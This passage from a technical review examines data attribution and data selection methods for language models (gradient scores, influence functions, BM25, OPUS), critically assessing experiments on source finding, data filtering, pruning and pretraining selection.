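The difference between `repeat` and `base` measures how much the hardware alone changes the result. If this difference is as large as the typical `real[group]`, the groups are too small. In the first window of the 152-million-parameter model, removing 1% of the blocks changed the loss by only about 0.08%, so the test needs 32-bit arithmetic and no unrecorded randomness.

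It makes sense to start with `K = 1` and then try 10 and 100. If the correlation is high for one step but low for 100, the scores describe the updates correctly but shouldn't be used to support claims about removing examples. If it is low for one step, the formula or the program is wrong, and longer tests won't help find the error.

Longer tests take a lot of compute. The 48 retrainings for a single window in *MathaMAGICal* processed about 2.5 million blocks of text, 42% as many as the model's entire training run. The compute needed for a window doesn't depend on the length of the full run, so the share would be much smaller for a large pretraining run.

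## What the scores have achieved in finding sources and filtering data

Scores that poorly predict the results of retraining can still be useful. To find the source of a passage, a developer only needs a ranking with the source near the top. To clean a dataset, the developer only needs the lowest-scoring texts to be worse on average than the rest.

### Finding the source of a rewritten text

Wang and colleagues took three texts from GPT-2's training data: a Wikipedia passage about a band, a CNN article on Obama's election, and a web page about industrial ammonia production. GPT-4 turned each text into four queries. One is a near-copy, which contains the text word for word as the answer to a writing instruction. Two others, a paraphrase and a heavy paraphrase, reword the text. The last is a new text on a related topic, such as a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. For each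 query, they ranked about 320,000 training texts and recorded the position of the original.

| Query | First-order scores | Second-order scores | Influence functions | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Related topic | 145.6 | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

BM25 is a standard search formula that compares word frequencies and doesn't need a model. It did as well as the gradient scores on the first two queries and much better on the heavy paraphrases, which still contained most of the original names. So a word search is a good first step for finding the source of a reworded passage.

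The gradient scores did better only on related topics, where they placed the original in the top 0.05%. But the violinist story isn't a rewrite of the band's article, and nobody knows where that article should rank. Other texts about musicians may well have influenced the model more. The result shows that the scores depend on subject matter as well as wording, but not that they found the cause.

Wang and colleagues conclude that copyright holders may deserve payment even for output that doesn't resemble their work. But a ranking of the training texts can't justify a particular amount, because it doesn't show how much of the fall in loss each text caused.

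Ding and colleagues repeated the test with DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter model, and about 1,000 texts from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A random ranking would put the source at about position 500 on average.

| Query | SGD scores | Adam scores | Influence functions | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 166.4 | 3.4 | 140.8 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrase | 150.0 | 6.6 | 151.8 | 1.4 |
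| Heavy paraphrase | 192.6 | 96.6 | 152.6 | 169.8 |
| Related topic | 233.0 | 69.4 | 150.4 | 328.4 |

The Adam scores were far better than the SGD scores on every query, and better than BM25 on the last two.

### One method, two very different results

Both papers use the same formula to compute the SGD scores, which are in-run scores. These scores ranked the source of a near-copy 1st of 320,000 in one paper and 166th of 1,000 in the other.

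| | Wang and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The Pile, a mix of 16 kinds of text | First 10,000 lines of WikiText-2, about 350,000 tokens |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Not stated for this test |
| Length of texts | Up to 1,024 tokens | One sentence in the published example |
| Sources tested | 3 | Apparently 5 |

A mismatch between the formula and the optimiser can't fully explain the failure, because Wang and colleagues had the same mismatch and still found the source every time. If Ding and colleagues used an SGD run for their SGD scores, as they did in their pruning experiment, there was no mismatch in the case that failed.

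Part of the difference could be chance. All sixteen averages in the second table are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each comes from only five results. Four sources ranked first and one ranked 828th would give an average of 166.4, so the median rank would have been more informative.

Text length is another possible reason. Suppose the query is an exact copy of the source, so both have the gradient $g$ at the same parameters. The source's score is then proportional to $|g|^2$. A text with gradient $h$ can score higher only if $|h| > |g|$, because $g \cdot h$ is never more than $|g|\,|h|$. Lines in WikiText-2 range from short headings to long paragraphs, so their gradients probably differ a lot in size. The chunks that Wang and colleagues used were more uniform.

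The influence functions in the second table fit this explanation. The average rank they give the source stays between 141 and 153 whether the query is a near-copy or only shares a topic, as would happen if the ranking depended mainly on the size of each text's gradient. Adam's scaling reduces the weight of parameters with large gradients, so it may have helped by evening out these sizes. Dividing the SGD scores by the gradient norms would test this. If the source of a near-copy then moved to the top, the problem was the size of the gradients rather than the optimiser.

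The smaller pool may also have been harder to search than its size suggests. Consecutive lines of WikiText-2 come from the same article, and the published example is a sentence about the seizure of an arsenal in 1874. It was probably ranked against other sentences about the same arsenal, whereas most of the Pile is unrelated to any given query. This could explain the poor ranks for loose paraphrases, but not for near-copies. An error in the SGD baseline is also possible.

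Even a clean result would have limits, since similar text may not be influential. Yu and colleagues' use of invented facts is a better test, because their model could have learned those facts only from the planted documents.

### Removing harmful texts from pretraining data

To test filtering, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a random 10 billion tokens of the Pile and used the Pile's validation set as queries. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order scores. When the group removed these texts and retrained from scratch, the model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. Influence functions did slightly worse, though Wang and colleagues computed them only for the last linear layers.

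If the removed texts had been merely useless, skipping them would have saved about 16% of the steps. The larger saving suggests that some of them were slowing the model down. The comparison has no run with random removal, but the original run already serves as that control. A filtering run as long as the group's main run, which lasted 500,000 steps or about 8 billion tokens, wouldn't have to repeat any data, so removing texts at random would leave the mix of data unchanged.

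The result is good evidence that SGD scores can find bad data for a model trained with AdamW, but it doesn't show that filtering saves computation. A developer who wants one model has to train twice, using 1.75 times the original computation in total. If the scoring run serves no other purpose, it takes four runs on the filtered data to save as much computation as the scoring run used. The method makes more sense if a small model can choose data for a larger one, which this experiment didn't test.

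A negative score may also reflect when the model saw a text. Wang and colleagues tracked the total scores of whole categories of text for a mathematical query over the first 10,000 steps. ArXiv papers contributed far out of proportion to their share of the data. General web pages had a positive total score for the first few steps, then a negative one that later approached zero. So two equally good web pages could get scores with opposite signs because the model saw one earlier. This effect is probably weaker when the queries cover the whole Pile. A developer can check for it by comparing the share of negative scores at different stages of the run.

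### Pruning a sentiment dataset

Ding and colleagues tested pruning on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 5,000 sentences for five epochs, then removed some of the sentences and retrained. The table shows percent accuracy on 872 validation sentences, averaged over three random seeds.

| Training and scores | Removed | Lowest scores removed | Random removal | Highest scores removed |
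|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 10% | 88.8 | 87.0 | 85.6 |
| Adam | 20% | 87.2 | 86.8 | 86.1 |
| Adam | 30% | 86.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| SGD | 10% | 83.9 | 81.3 | 81.2 |
| SGD | 20% | 82.3 | 77.1 | 76.5 |
| SGD | 30% | 71.2 | 67.6 | 63.8 |

The order is right in every row, but with Adam the gains over random removal are only 1.7, 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points, or about 15, 3 and 7 sentences. Removing the best 20% of the data also did less damage than removing the best 10%, so differences of half a point may well be noise. The table has no result for training on all 5,000 sentences, which would show whether pruning helped.

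SGD scores improved on random removal by 2.6, 5.2 and 3.6 points, more than Adam scores did. Ding and colleagues see the low accuracies in the SGD rows as evidence that SGD scores lead to worse pruning, but each row uses the same optimiser for the scored run and the retraining, and accuracy under SGD falls sharply even when the removal is random. This is probably because SGD was learning slowly and a smaller dataset meant fewer steps, about 1,100 after removing 30% compared with 1,400 after removing 10%.

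To test whether Adam scores choose sentences better than SGD scores for a model trained with Adam, one would train once with AdamW, compute both kinds of score in that run, remove the same number of sentences by each ranking, and retrain with AdamW from the same seeds. Ding and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would need few extra runs because both methods could use the same random-removal results.

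### Selecting data for an AdamW run

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* comes closer to making the missing comparison. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B with AdamW on 1% of the Tulu 3 instruction dataset. At each step, they scored eight candidates against 16 multilingual questions and trained on the best four or six. They compared this online selection with offline selection, in which they scored the data over a finished run and then retrained on a fixed subset. The table gives perplexity on the full test set (lower is better).

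| Method | All parameters, keep 4 of 8 | All parameters, keep 6 of 8 | LoRA, keep 4 of 8 | LoRA, keep 6 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| SGD-influence, online | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

With online selection, matching the score's formula to the optimiser lowered perplexity by 6% to 7% when all parameters were trained. With LoRA, the gain was 2.5% when half the candidates were kept and within the noise when six were kept. This is the best available evidence that correcting for AdamW improves selection, but the scores tested follow an example's effect over several steps, unlike the linearised Adam score. The experiments did not include random selection, so they do not show whether either score is worth computing.

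The number of later steps that a score covers is its horizon, $K$. With $K = 0$ the program scores only the immediate update. A longer horizon includes more of an example's real effect but accumulates more approximation error. On handwritten digits, Deng and colleagues tried horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps with a small fully connected network. The best horizon grew as the learning rate fell:

| Learning rate | Best horizon |
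|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 steps |
| 0.001 | 10 steps |
| 0.0001 | 25 steps |

At the lowest rate, the longest horizon they tried worked best, so an even longer one might have done better. For Llama they used a horizon of 2. The sweep doesn't include $K = 0$, so it doesn't measure how much one-step scores lose by ignoring later steps.

Online selection with these short horizons matched or beat offline selection in all four of Deng and colleagues' settings, two with digits and two with Llama. They attribute this to the error that builds up over a full run. But online selection also adapts to the current model, while offline selection fixes the subset in advance. They also tuned the horizon on validation data, which gave the online method an extra advantage.

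The look-ahead may also require a lot of computation. The published pseudocode doesn't show how to predict an effect several steps ahead when those steps haven't happened yet. A program could take $K$ trial steps before each real one, but this would multiply the training time.

### Pretraining with OPUS

*OPUS* applies optimiser-aware selection to larger models, pretraining GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered web corpus. The queries were web documents that resembled the test benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy on ten benchmarks. GREATS is the selection method based on SGD scores. The last column leaves out WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to.

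| Model and optimiser | Random | GREATS | OPUS | Gain over random | Gain without WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, AdamW | 39.3 | 39.7 | 41.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Large, Muon | 39.7 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| XL, AdamW | 40.4 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| XL, Muon | 40.3 | 39.2 | 41.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Most of the gain for XL with Muon comes from WSC, where accuracy rose from 36.54% (38 of 104 correct) to 48.08% (50 of 104). Each question has two options, so even the better result is below chance. Many of the other models also score exactly 36.54%, probably because they always choose the same option. The 12 extra correct answers therefore don't show better language understanding.

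The gain for GPT-2 Large with Muon is also doubtful. The group tried seven combinations of settings for this model and took the main result from the best one. The other six averaged 39.7, the same as random selection. Doubling the length of the compressed gradients, which should make the scores more accurate, lowered the result from 40.3 to 39.3. Differences of up to a point between single runs therefore mean little. The 2.1-point gain with AdamW is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on WSC.

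Other tests support a modest benefit. On six benchmarks not used to choose the queries, GPT-2 XL averaged 40.1 with OPUS, 39.4 with GREATS and 38.1 with random selection. On held-out text from ten subject areas, the XL model trained with Muon scored 3.26 with OPUS and 3.37 with random selection, where lower is better. (The paper calls these figures perplexities, but they look like losses.) Training on the sequences with the highest loss, which requires no gradient comparisons, did almost as well as OPUS, at 3.28.

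The largest gain came from FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. When OPUS selected from its medium-quality documents, the average score of GPT-2 XL trained with Muon rose 3.2 points, from 41.8 to 45.0. Without WSC, the gain was 1.5 points. When OPUS selected from the high-quality documents, the average rose by only 0.5 points.

On the same corpus, GPT-2 XL needed 17 billion tokens with OPUS to reach the validation loss that it reached after 60 billion with random selection. The group calls this comparison conservative because OPUS chose from medium-quality documents, while the random run used high-quality ones. But medium-quality documents make up 60% of the corpus. If the validation set has the same mix, OPUS trained on text more like the validation set, which may account for much of the reduction in tokens.

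OPUS beat GREATS in all four FineWeb settings, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser correction. OPUS also picks examples partly at random, favouring those with better scores. Always taking the best-scoring examples lowered the XL average with Muon from 41.8 to 40.5, and replacing the benchmark-like queries with ordinary held-out text lowered it to 41.0. Without WSC, the ordinary queries did slightly better than the benchmark-like ones. The group reports no version of OPUS that uses unscaled gradients but is otherwise unchanged, a comparison also missing from the SST-2 experiment.

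The last experiment continued training Qwen3-8B-Base on scientific text. With OPUS, 0.5 billion tokens gave better average results on two science benchmarks than 3 billion randomly chosen tokens, which the group calls a sixfold gain in data efficiency. However, OPUS's results peaked at 0.5 billion tokens. If random selection also levelled off early, most of its 3 billion tokens were unnecessary, and the sixfold figure overstates the gain. A fairer measure would be the smallest number of random tokens that matches OPUS's accuracy, if any number does.
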